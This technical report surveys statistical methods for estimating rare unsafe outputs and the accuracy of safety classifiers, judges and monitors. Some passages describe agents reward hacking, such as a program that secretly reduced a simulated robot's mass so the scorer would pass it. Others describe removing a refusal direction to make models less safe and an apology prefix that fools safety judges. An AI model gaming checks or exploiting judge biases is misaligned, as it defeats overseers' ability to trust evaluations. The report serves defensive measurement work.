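The score comes from Pinterest's existing safety models. The settings ν and γ control how much views and scores matter. When both are 1, the weight is close to views times score. The small constant ε keeps a very low score from reducing an item's chance of being sampled to zero. Items without a score are given a substitute, such as the day's median score, so that new content can still enter the sample.

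To draw a sample of m items from a huge stream, the system gives each item a random number U between 0 and 1, computes −log(U) / weight, and keeps the m smallest results. Items with more weight tend to get smaller results. A language model then labels the sample, and the estimate is:

prevalence = sum of (views × label ÷ chance of being drawn) / sum of (views ÷ chance of being drawn)

The label is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. This is the Hansen–Hurwitz form of the estimator, which applies when an item can be drawn more than once. The Horvitz–Thompson form applies when each item can appear only once.

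The safety scores affect only what gets labeled. If they become less accurate, the estimate stays right on average, but its confidence interval may widen. When a score model changes, Dobi and colleagues check this by running the estimate with both the old and new scores and confirming that the results agree within sampling error.

In three policy areas, samples chosen with the scores contained 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violations as samples chosen by views alone. This doesn't mean that Pinterest needed 6 to 11 times fewer labels for the same precision. When violations are rare and both settings are 1, the number of labels needed, relative to sampling by views, is about:

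average score × average of (1 / score) among violations

The saving in labels can at most equal the increase in violations, and equals it only if all violations get the same score. In the paper's simulation, where the scores are good, the formulas imply a 3.9-fold increase in violations and a 3.6-fold reduction in labels. Suppose instead that one view in 1,000 is of a violation, ordinary items score 1, 90% of violations score 10, and the other 10% score 0.1. The sample would contain about nine times as many violations, but the developer would need about 10% more labels than without scores, because the low-scored violations rarely appear and each counts about ten times when it does.

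Pinterest's dashboards also show an effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It helps detect when a few heavily weighted items dominate the result, but it doesn't measure precision for rare violations. In the simulation, the effective sample size would be about 38% of the number of labels, even though using the scores makes the estimate much more precise.

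Pinterest doesn't publish its prevalence figures, but it reports that with between 10,000 and 100,000 labels a day, it can usually detect a relative change of 5% to 6.5% between two weeks. If those figures follow from the paper's formulas, none of the three kinds of violation can be much rarer than one in 2,000 views. The study is therefore good evidence that the method works for uncommon violations, but it doesn't test failures that happen once in a million outputs.

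The largest reported savings come from replacing human reviewers with a language model. This made labeling more than ten times cheaper and about 15 times faster, assuming the model's labels are good enough.

### Sampling from a less safe model

Choosing from a log works only if the log contains failures. When failures are rarer than that, a developer can generate them with a modified model that fails more often, then correct for the modification. This is importance sampling, and the correction is again a weight:

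weight of an output = its probability under the original model ÷ its probability under the less safe variant

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failures' weights divided by the number of outputs sampled from the variant. Suppose the original fails once in 10,000 outputs, the variant fails once in five, and every kind of failure is exactly 2,000 times as common in the variant. Each failure then has a weight of 1/2,000. About 100 of 500 outputs from the variant would be failures, so the estimated rate would be 100 × (1/2,000) ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000.

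With Q for the true failure rate and k for the number of samples, the variance of the estimate is:

(Q × average weight of a failure − Q²) / k

The average weights failures by how often the original model produces them. In this ideal example, the standard error is about 9% of the estimate. Random sampling from the original model would need 1.25 million outputs to match that precision. Real variants don't make every failure more common by the same factor, so they reduce the number of outputs needed by much less.

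Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested importance sampling on very small language models, with at most four layers. They estimated how often a model would produce one particular next token (a word or piece of a word) after a random string of text. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000, and each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. Importance sampling did better than the alternatives, which included fitting a statistical distribution to the model's internal numbers and extending it to rare values.

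That alternative does have the advantage of not needing to find an example of the rare output. Importance sampling needs one, and will probably return an estimate of zero if the search fails. Wu and Hilton give the extreme case of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

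### How well the method works on harmful requests

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to full responses from larger models. They first sent 313 harmful requests to five models that had been trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. The figures for Olmo-3-7B were 0.3% and 17.9%.

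To build a less safe variant, they compared a model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests. The difference gave them a direction associated with refusing, and they partly removed it while the model generated text. Removing more of it produces more failures but makes the variant less like the original. A response's weight is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences between the two models can compound into very uneven weights over a long answer.

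To reduce this problem, the researchers mixed the variant's token probabilities with the original's. They also had the variant write only the first part of the answer. The original wrote the rest, where every ratio is therefore 1. They tried many combinations of these settings on a tenth of the requests and chose the one expected to give the smallest error.

With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 samples of the original model. According to the paper, the overall savings are 10 to 20 times, and 500 samples are enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. In a separate test on flattery and made-up facts, the method's advantage was larger for the rarer behavior.

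The comparison is weakest at the lowest rates. If a request has a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 samples will contain no failures. The researchers left requests with no observed failures out of the comparison. A single failure in 10,000 samples is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The results are more convincing for rates near 1 in 1,000, where the reference figure is based on about ten failures.

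Some published estimates are far lower. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated failure rate was 5 in a trillion. Such a rate is too low to check by sampling the original model. The estimate may mean that Phi-4 almost never fails on this request, or only that it almost never fails in the ways the variant does.

This blind spot can be large even when the method is unbiased. Suppose the original model produces one kind of failure at a rate of 1 in 100,000 and another at 9 in 100,000. The variant produces the first kind in a fifth of its outputs, but the second in only one in a million. In about 1,999 out of every 2,000 experiments with 500 samples, the second kind never appears, so the estimate is roughly ten times too low. In the other experiment, a single output with a weight of 90 raises the estimate to 18%. The average over all experiments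 is correct, but a developer who runs only one will almost certainly get an estimate that is too low, with a small apparent error.

If the variant can't produce the second kind, no number of samples will correct the estimate. Mixing in some of the original's token probabilities prevents this in theory, since anything the original can write then has some chance of appearing. In practice, that chance may be tiny for a long answer, because the variant can make the answer less likely at every token.

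### Alternatives to weighting a variant's outputs

Another method also uses a less safe variant, but with a trend line instead of weights. Its developers blended the next-token scores of Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, with those of a version that no longer tends to refuse. They measured how often different blends complied with a harmful request. The logarithm of this rate fell roughly in a straight line as the original model's share increased, so they extended the line to a 100% share to estimate the original model's rate.

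The method reportedly needed up to 30 times fewer rollouts (complete sampled outputs) than random sampling, and it also beat importance sampling in the same test. The test used AUROC to measure how well the method separated requests that the model complied with at least once in 100,000 rollouts from requests that it never complied with. AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so a method that put every rate ten times too high would get the same score. The 30-fold saving therefore applies to ranking requests by risk and may not apply to measuring the rates. The straight line is also only an observed pattern, and it might not hold for failures that the less safe version rarely produces.

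In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, not from a variant. They regularly shift their sampling toward unfinished outputs that look more likely to end in a failure, which requires a way to identify those outputs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that training a model to do this is hard when ordinary sampling supplies only one failure per 10,000 or 100,000 outputs to learn from.

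These methods estimate how often a system fails in use only if the test requests are also representative of real ones. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword each harmful request in 25 ordinary ways, and the estimated failure rate often changed by several orders of magnitude. One rewording raised the estimate for a request from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A real-world rate has to average over the ways people ask, weighted by how often they ask each way.

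### When test cases don't resemble real ones

All the weights assume that the test cases within each class resemble those that occur in real use. Reweighting changes how much failures and benign cases count, but it can't change which kinds of each the test set contains.

Evaluators often break this assumption on purpose by choosing benign cases that look dangerous, as RewardBench does. Suppose a scorer wrongly flags 15% of these hard cases and 0.5% of ordinary benign ones, and only 2% of benign cases in use are hard. Its false positive rate is about 0.8% in use, but about 7.8% on a test set where half the benign cases are hard. At 1% prevalence and with Model A's sensitivity, the scorer's true precision is about 20%, but reweighting the test results by class alone would give 2.5%.

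The developer can fix this by weighting hard and ordinary benign cases separately. But with 250 of each in the test set, the ordinary cases would yield only about one false alarm, and each ordinary case would count 49 times as much as a hard one. The hard cases also have to resemble those that real users send, and they may not if a researcher wrote them to trick the scorer.

Synthetic failures cause the opposite problem if they are easier to recognize than real ones. A scorer that catches 80% of the failures in a test set but only 40% of those that occur in real use will miss 60 of every 100 real failures, rather than the 20 expected from the test results. Separate weights can't fix this if every failure in the test set is synthetic, as in Deshpande and colleagues' benchmark, because there are no real failures to weight more heavily.

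The developer can check the error rates without labels by comparing the predicted share of flagged outputs with the real one. At 1% prevalence, Model A should flag 1.19% of outputs. If it flags 3% of real outputs, either failures are more common than the developer thought or at least two percentage points are false alarms. In the second case, the real false positive rate is at least about 2%, twice the rate measured in the test. A match is less informative because failures have so little effect on the total. Model A would still flag 0.99% of outputs even if it caught no real failures.

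### Failures found by search

A developer can also search for a scorer's mistakes directly. *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method that uses a reward model to find its own errors. To find good responses that get low scores, REFORM starts with a language model trained to give good responses. At each step, the language model proposes its most likely next tokens, and REFORM chooses among them mainly by lowest score. To find bad responses that get high scores, it starts with a model trained on reversed preferences and looks for the highest score instead.

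REFORM keeps a new response only if the reward model misranks it, for example by scoring a new good response below the original bad one. The researchers applied this to 5% of the training pairs and retrained the reward model with the mistakes corrected. On average, the new model was more robust to changes such as misspellings and added length. Its accuracy on 512 ordinary test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another, but these differences are within sampling error.

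REFORM's search proves that the reward model can make these mistakes, and correcting them seems to help, but the search can't show how often they happen in use. REFORM chooses the most extreme option at each step, so the responses it finds have no known selection probability to divide by when estimating a real-world rate. Pathmanathan and Huang also say that finding every possible failure may be infeasible. According to Wu and Hilton, a search method can be turned into importance sampling if its probabilities can be calculated. For REFORM, that would mean choosing tokens at random with known probabilities.

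Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, search for disagreements between reward models. They took 1,000 prompts with responses from various language models and put the scores of ten reward models on a common scale. For each of the 45 pairs of reward models, they picked the ten response pairs on which the two models' preferences differed most. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged all 450 response pairs.

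The reward models agreed with Claude on between 24.9% and 91.6% of the pairs they competed on. The ranking differed substantially from the one on RewardBench 2, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B did much worse than it had there, at 24.9%. When two models prefer different responses, one of them has to be wrong, so the average should be close to 50% however good the models are. The average of the ten published figures is 49.9%. Skywork's score therefore doesn't mean that it misjudges three-quarters of ordinary pairs. The scores measure how often Claude agrees with each model when two models disagree, and they leave out any mistakes that all the models share.

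A search for failures can help estimate a failure rate if it covers a fixed set of real outputs. Suppose a developer searches a log of a million outputs and confirms 40 failures. The failure rate in the log is then at least 0.004%. The developer can count those 40 once each and randomly sample the rest. If a sample of 3,000 contains no failures, the 95% upper limit for the whole log is about 0.1%, by the rule of three.

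## How are rare unsafe outputs picked out among many safe ones?

A developer needs data to choose the threshold that turns a score into a detector. With a reward model, where low scores are bad, one way is to score a large sample of benign outputs and set the threshold so that only 1 in 100 of them scores below it. Flagging every output below the threshold then gives a false positive rate of about 1%.

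With this method, the developer can set the threshold without examples of failures and needs them only to measure how many the threshold catches. If failures are very rare, even unlabeled traffic is enough to set it, since nearly all of that traffic is benign.

Moving a safety scorer's threshold to miss fewer harmful cases makes it wrongly flag more safe ones. *CT0* (2026) tested a fast scorer, where a high score means harm, on 2,000 harmful requests and 210 benign ones that resemble attacks. With the threshold at 0.3, the scorer caught 88.9% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the benign ones. At 0.2, it caught 95.5% and wrongly flagged 16.2%.

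If 1% of requests were harmful, the lower threshold would catch about seven more harmful requests in every 10,000 and raise about 940 more false alarms. Only 0.7% of the newly flagged requests would be harmful, so a reviewer would do about as well by picking requests at random. Precision across all flags would be 5.6%, which looks better because it includes the easier cases that the higher threshold already caught. These figures are rough because only 20 benign requests scored between the two thresholds. Ordinary benign requests would probably cause fewer false alarms.

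A threshold change can also look very different on real traffic and on an enriched test set. Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Bielik Guard*, present a Polish safety classifier whose first version overreacted to text about crime. The second version has a corrected threshold for crime. On 3,000 real user prompts, the published rates imply that false alarms fell from 36 to 19 and harmful prompts caught fell from 74 to 66. On a benchmark of 520 toxic prompts, nearly all about crime, sensitivity fell from 70.2% to 55.7%. A developer who looked only at the benchmark would see mostly the cost of the change. (The paper attributes the difference to the threshold alone, but AUROC on the benchmark also fell slightly, which a new threshold can't cause.)

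### Precision when one output in 10,000 is a failure

Rearranging the earlier formula for the odds that a flag is correct gives:

precision = prevalence × sensitivity / [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate]

The top line is the share of all outputs that are correctly flagged failures, and the bottom line is the share that the detector flags. The table applies this to Model B, which catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 4% of benign outputs. The last column gives the false positive rate at which half of its flags would be actual failures, if it still caught 80% of failures.

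| Prevalence | Precision | False alarms per failure caught | False positive rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 0.45 | 8.9% |
| 1% | 17% | 5 | 0.81% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 50 | 0.080% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 500 | 0.008% |

At 1 failure in 10,000, B's false positive rate would have to fall by a factor of 500. Better sensitivity would hardly help, because even if B caught every failure, its precision would rise only from 0.20% to 0.25%.

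Such a low false positive rate is also hard to verify. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below 0.008% takes about 37,500 benign outputs with no false alarms. A smaller test with no false alarms would give a misleading estimated precision of 100% at any prevalence. *SITO* instead calculates a cautious lower bound on precision from the lower confidence limit for sensitivity and the upper limit for the false positive rate. If a detector with a known sensitivity of 80% raises no false alarms on 500 benign cases, the upper limit for its false positive rate is 0.6%. Its precision could then be as low as 57% at 1% prevalence and 1.3% at 1 in 10,000.

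### A second check on the flags

If no single detector is precise enough, a developer can run one that needs little compute on every output and a more accurate one on whatever the first flags. Suppose the second model has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and the system blocks only what both models flag. In the running example, B flags 80 failures and 396 benign outputs. The second model also flags 72 of those failures and about four of the benign outputs. Precision rises from 17% to 95%, sensitivity falls from 80% to 72%, and the second model runs on fewer than 5% of the outputs.

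The second model can remove false alarms, but it can't recover the 20 failures that B passed, so each stage must miss very few failures. Face detectors are an older example, since almost none of the patches they examine in a photograph contain a face. *Robust Real-time Extraction of Fiducial Facial Feature Points using Haar-like Features* (2015) describes a cascade of 15 stages. Each must keep at least 99.5% of the faces and may keep up to half of everything else. At those limits, the 15 stages together keep about 93% of the faces (0.995^15) and 0.003% of the rest (0.5^15). The simple early stages reject most patches, so the slower later ones rarely run.

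Two stages may not be enough when failures are very rare. If 1 in 10,000 outputs is a failure, a million outputs contain 100 failures. B and the second model together would catch 72 of them and raise 400 false alarms, a precision of 15%.

These figures for B and the second model assume independent errors, meaning that the second model is no more likely to flag a benign output because B flagged it. The second model's 1% false positive rate amounts to 99 of the 9,900 benign outputs in the running example. With independent errors, about four of those 99 are also among B's false alarms. If both models tend to wrongly flag the same benign outputs, all 99 could be. In that extreme case, if the second model also confirms all 80 failures that B caught, sensitivity is 80% but precision is only 45%.

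A developer can avoid this assumption by measuring the second model's error rates only on outputs that B has flagged. Multiplying these rates by B's gives the right answer no matter how much the two models' errors overlap.

### How much judges' errors overlap

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had the same judge compare each pair of answers several times and took the majority verdict. On 419 deliberately tricky pairs, the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

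Those three figures are weak evidence by themselves. The judge was right less than half the time, so five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%. The correlations between errors are more informative. They ranged from 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and from 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. A correlation of 0 means the errors are independent, and 1 means repeated votes are always right or wrong together.

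Yang and colleagues used a formula that predicts a jury's accuracy from this correlation. Its predictions came within two percentage points of every measured result for these juries, while the usual formula for independent votes was typically off by eight or nine points. If a judge is right 80% of the time and its errors have a correlation of 0.7, the corrected formula predicts that five votes raise its accuracy to only about 81%, compared with 94% if the votes were independent.

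Unsurprisingly, a model repeats its own mistakes, and a developer would normally choose a different model for the second check. But juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent, perhaps partly because they all had the same prompt. The test pairs weren't rare safety failures, so errors could overlap more or less in a real screening system.

Different safety judges can be biased toward the same phrases. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) added an apology for being unable to answer to the start of a response, left the rest unchanged, and asked 11 judges which version was safer. The correct answer was a tie, but nine of the judges favored the apologetic version, by 39 to 97 percentage points. A harmful output that opens with an apology could therefore get past two judges nearly as easily as one.

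Juries of different models agreed better with human labels and were less affected by such cues, but even the best juries were still sensitive to them. Some combinations should work better than others, because the apology had almost no effect on Command R Plus's judgments, while Command R disfavored it by 49 points. All 11 judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may not have the same weakness.

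### An ensemble for mostly benign data

Combining models can also help when developers have very few failures to learn from. Yoon, Myoung and colleagues (2023), in *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback*, tested this on image generators. One of them drew churches, and 11.4% of its images contained a stock-photo watermark, which the researchers wanted to prevent. They collected 30 watermarked images, with about three minutes of human labeling, and used them as follows:

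1. They gave all 30 watermarked images to each of five reward models.
2. They added 30 benign images for each model, drawn at random from a larger pool.
3. They trained each model to estimate the probability that an image is benign.
4. They multiplied the five probabilities to get the final score.

The generator then used this score to steer each image away from watermarks while producing it. The score is the product of the five models' outputs, so it is high only if all five outputs are high. Each model learns from balanced data, but together the five train on up to 150 benign images.

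The researchers also used ten examples to try to stop a generator of handwritten digits from drawing sevens with a crossbar. The table shows the share of unwanted images that remained.

| | Watermarks | Crossed sevens |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model | 11.4% | 11.9% |
| One model, balanced data | 3.02% | 1.30% |
| One model, all the data | 3.84% | 0.98% |
| Five models, scores multiplied | 1.36% | 0.60% |
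| Five models, stronger steering | 0.76% | 0.42% |

With the same data, the five models left about two-thirds fewer watermarks and 40% fewer crossed sevens than one model did. Adding benign images had a less clear effect on a single model, which got worse on churches but better on digits.

Multiplying the scores lets any one model reject a good output. If five detectors each wrongly flagged 4% of benign outputs, independently of one another, together they would flag 18%. An image generator can produce a different image, though Yoon and colleagues checked the variety of the results only by eye. A chatbot that refused 18% of harmless requests would be far less useful. The minority veto described earlier is milder, since it required four objections out of 14.

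All five models also learn from the same few failures, so they may all miss kinds of failure that those examples don't include. Collecting more failures takes more labeling once the method works. The researchers estimate that finding about ten more for a second round could take around 1,000 labels.

### Safety classifiers on benchmarks and real traffic

Most published comparisons of safety classifiers use test sets with a far higher share of failures than ordinary traffic. *CT0*, for example, reports a precision of 98.4% for a version that sends unclear requests to a second model, but about 90% of its test requests are harmful. If only 1% of requests were harmful, the same error rates would give a precision of 6%.

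Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, compared 14 open classifiers on 79,331 prompts, of which 54.7% are unsafe. They ranked the classifiers by sensitivity, which ranged from 16% to 84%, because they consider missed harm worse than false alarms. The table adds false positive rates, calculated from the published sensitivity and precision, and what the precision would be if only 1% of prompts were unsafe. Qwen Guard appears twice because it can label a prompt "controversial" as well as safe or unsafe.

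| Classifier | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision on the test set | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard, controversial = unsafe | 84.0% | 46% | 68.8% | 1.8% |
| Nemotron Safety | 77.3% | 31% | 74.9% | 2.4% |
| Qwen Guard, controversial = safe | 46.8% | 7% | 89.1% | 6.4% |
| ShieldGemma | 45.5% | 12% | 82.2% | 3.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 33.3% | 11% | 78.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 24.9% | 7% | 80.7% | 3.4% |

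(The paper's confusion matrices show more false alarms than this for every model except Qwen Guard. The figures here agree with its published accuracies.)

Qwen Guard came first by flagging nearly half of the benign prompts. If its "controversial" label counts as safe, it falls to tenth place, but it still catches slightly more than ShieldGemma with fewer false alarms. The ranking therefore depends heavily on each classifier's threshold, and a low-ranked classifier may only need a different one.

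The benign prompts also make the test unusually hard. They all come from one collection of text, in which a prompt counts as unsafe if its automatic toxicity score is above 0.5. A prompt that scores 0.49 counts as benign, so some of the false alarms are disagreements about borderline text. Raising the cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers Qwen Guard's precision from 96.5% to 33.8%, although its verdicts stay the same.

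Results from real users are more directly relevant. On the 3,000 Polish prompts, Wróbel and colleagues measured a precision of 77.7% for Bielik Guard, 31.6% for HerBERT-PL-Guard, 13.6% for Llama Guard 3 and 11.4% for Qwen3Guard. The published rates imply that Bielik Guard caught 66 harmful prompts with 19 false alarms, while HerBERT-PL-Guard caught 65 with 141 false alarms.

*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 had a precision of 99.3%, a sensitivity of 73.6% and a false positive rate of 4.8% on a test set of 5,761 harmful and 600 harmless prompts. If only 2.5% of prompts were harmful, roughly the share that Bielik Guard's first version found in the Polish traffic, the same sensitivity and false positive rate would give a precision of 28%. The rarity of harmful prompts can therefore explain most of the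 fall from 99.3% to 13.6%. The rest must come from other differences, such as the prompts, the language or the definition of harm.

*Baszta* (2026), a paper on another Polish classifier, points out that Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard also cover privacy, elections and other subjects outside the five Polish categories. Some of their apparent false alarms could therefore be correct under their own definitions of unsafe content. The paper also warns against assuming that a ranking from enriched tests will hold on real traffic.

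### A laboratory's figures for false alarms

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's two-stage system for protecting its Claude models from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Classifiers that need little compute screen all traffic and send only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that need more. The full system, which also includes classifiers that use the model's internal activations, refuses 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation.

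The false positive rate can't be much higher than 0.05%, though the two aren't the same because some of those refusals are correct. This is far below the 7% to 46% in the benchmark comparison. Precision could still be low. If 1 request in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught 80% of these, only 80 of the 500 refusals in every million requests would be correct, a precision of 16%.

An average over all traffic can also hide high error rates for particular users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the previous generation, reports false positive rates of 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and 26% on those from GPQA, a harder science test. If questions like those from GPQA made up 0.1% of traffic, wrongly refusing 26% of them would add less than 0.03 percentage points to the overall refusal rate. In the paper's tests, larger classifiers generally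 made fewer of these mistakes.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* announcement describes the increase in refusals on production traffic as not statistically significant. The increase may have been due to chance, but a real increase is still possible.

### Finding hacks in long records

An AI agent's work can contain a single unsafe step among hundreds of ordinary ones. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces HackBench, a benchmark of 169 records of agents doing machine-learning research. Every record contains reward hacking, such as training on the test data, but the median record has 264 commands and only one hacking command. The median share of hacking commands in a record is 0.6%. The monitor, a language model that reads the whole record, has to identify the exact hacking commands.

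In 41 of the records, the agent committed the hack itself. In the other 128, a language model inserted hacking commands into an existing record and changed the later computer output to match. Two more models checked the result, and people decided the cases where the models' verdicts differed. GPT-5.6 Sol screened the records to find candidates for natural hacks, so hacks it can't recognize may be missing from the benchmark.

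Claude Opus 5 did best of the eight monitors, with a precision of 69.7%, a sensitivity of 72.6% and an F1 of 64.9%, averaged over the records. GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly the same sensitivity (68.6%) but lower precision (54.8%). GLM-5.2 came last, with an F1 of 32.3%.

A precision of 70% is high for such rare targets. Model B's error rates would give about 11%. On a typical record with one hack, Claude's results correspond to a false positive rate of roughly 0.1% per command. But records contain many commands, so if the false alarms were spread evenly, Claude would flag at least one command in 23% of clean records of the same length. If 100 of 10,000 records contained a hack, it would flag about 2,300 clean records and at most 100 hacked ones. Claude might raise fewer false alarms on clean records, but HackBench has none to test this.

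A transcript may also leave out evidence that a monitor needs. Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, gave a language model the task, the agent's transcript and the final result, and asked whether the agent had hacked. The model missed 65% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. Its accuracy averaged 36.4% over three trials. (These percentages fit a sample of 40 hacked and 40 honest runs, although the paper's wording could also mean 40 in total.)

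The researchers conclude that transcripts don't contain enough information. But a model with no useful information should be right about half the time, so something else probably went wrong as well. For example, the model may have used a narrower definition of hacking than the annotators, who included failed attempts.

BenchShield, their own system, also records what happens outside the transcript, including which files the scoring program reads and where the reward comes from. In one task, an agent had to write a program that moves a simulated robot. The program secretly reduced the robot's mass to almost nothing when the scorer ran it, so nearly any movement would pass. Reviewers can catch this by reading the submitted program and its revisions, even though the agent never altered the robot itself during the run.

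In a test of 144 runs, BenchShield reached a verdict on 126 and was right on 96% of those. It identified 50 of the 60 hacked runs and wrongly accused the agent in 3 of the 84 honest ones. Most of its other errors were runs on which it gave no verdict. If 1% of runs contained a hack, about 19% of its accusations would be correct, but this estimate rests on three false alarms, so the true figure could be well above or below that. The full analysis costs $5 to $10 a run, but the part that checks recorded events against fixed rules needs no language model and takes less than two minutes. A developer with many runs could screen them with those rules first and pay for the full analysis only on runs that look suspicious.

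## How does an imperfect judge distort a measured failure rate?

Developers also use judges to estimate how often a system fails, by reporting the share of outputs that the judge flags. As in the earlier comparison of judges, that share combines caught failures with false alarms:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

With Model B as the judge and a true failure rate of 1%, correctly flagged failures add 0.80 percentage points to the measured rate and false alarms add 3.96. The measured rate is 4.8%, and about five-sixths of it is false alarms. If the developer fixed half of the failures, the measured rate would fall only to 4.4%. A system that never failed would still have a measured failure rate of 4%.

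Model A gives 1.2%, which is close to the truth only because its 80 missed failures nearly offset its 99 false alarms.

The measured failure rate is correct when the number of failures the judge misses equals the number of false alarms it raises. For B, this happens at a true rate of 16.7%. B overstates the failure rate when the true rate is lower and understates it when the true rate is higher. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which "positive" means a correct answer, so its sensitivity is what this report calls specificity. The judge in that example catches 70% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones. It overstates failure rates below 25% and understates higher ones.

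### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the judge's error rates are known, the developer can solve the formula for the true rate:

corrected rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Its denominator, Youden's J, is the factor by which a judge shrinks differences between models' failure rates. For B, the correction gives (4.76% − 4%) / 0.76, or 1%.

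When failures are rare, the corrected failure rate depends on the small difference between two much larger numbers, the share of outputs the judge flags and its false positive rate. If the developer estimates B's false positive rate at 4.5% instead of 4%, the corrected rate falls from 1% to about 0.3%. At 4.8%, it is slightly negative. Errors in estimating sensitivity matter much less. If the developer estimates it at 70% instead of 80%, the corrected rate is 1.15%, and at 90% it is 0.88%.

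An error of half a percentage point in B's estimated false positive rate is ordinary, since the standard error is about 0.9 points with 500 benign cases in the calibration set. Overestimating the rate is more dangerous than underestimating it, because it makes the system look safer than it is. An evaluator who fills the calibration set with harmless outputs that look dangerous is likely to overestimate it.

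### Intervals and the calibration set

Lee and colleagues calculate a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Write x for the corrected rate, y for the measured rate, s for sensitivity, f for the false positive rate and n for the number of outputs judged. The variance of the corrected rate is then approximately:

[y(1 − y) / n + (1 − x)² × f(1 − f) / benign labels + x² × s(1 − s) / failure labels] / J²

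The method also adds a few imaginary cases to each count, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples. It cuts the interval off at 0% and 100%.

Suppose B flags 476 of 10,000 outputs, and the calibration set has 500 failures and 500 benign cases. If we assume B's verdicts are correct, the interval runs from 4.3% to 5.2% and excludes the true rate of 1%. The interval from Lee and colleagues includes the true rate, but it runs from 0% to about 3.1%, so the developer can't tell whether the system never fails or fails three times in 100.

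In simulations, the corrected intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, as they should, while the uncorrected ones almost never did. The simulated rates ran from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points, so the results provide little evidence about rates near 1%.

Most of the uncertainty in the example comes from the benign cases, so an even split wastes labels. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling a small pilot set, such as ten cases of each class, and then using this ratio, restated here for failures:

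failures ÷ benign cases = (flagged share ÷ passed share) × √(miss rate ÷ false positive rate)

For B, this rule makes failures about 10% of the calibration set. The rule assumes the judge is accurate enough that the measured failure rate is close to the true rate. Minimizing the variance directly would make them about 2% of the set. The rule's variance is only about 7% above the minimum here, while an even split nearly doubles the variance.

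The developer could also skip the judge and have people label random outputs. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than this does with the same number of human labels, assuming unlimited judge verdicts. By their formula, B helps only if the failure rate is between about 10% and 69%. At a failure rate of 1%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity would need more than 99% on both to help. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

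### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge's average without estimating its sensitivity or false positive rate:

estimate = flagged share of all outputs + average of (human label − judge label) in a labeled sample

Each label is 1 for a failure and 0 for a benign case. In a random sample of 1,000 outputs with 10 failures, judge B would flag about 48, giving a rate of about 4.8% instead of 1%. The developer subtracts this 3.8-point difference from B's overall rate of 4.8% and gets 1%.

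A later version, PPI++, lets the developer choose how much to rely on the judge:

estimate = failure rate in the labeled sample + λ × (flagged share of all outputs − flagged share of the labeled sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best λ for B at a 1% failure rate is about 0.17.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples unless the judge is perfect. PPI++ with the best λ has the smallest variance that any standard method can reach. They confirmed this order on Chatbot Arena votes, using 10% of them as labels. The average 90% interval for a model's win rate was 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen.

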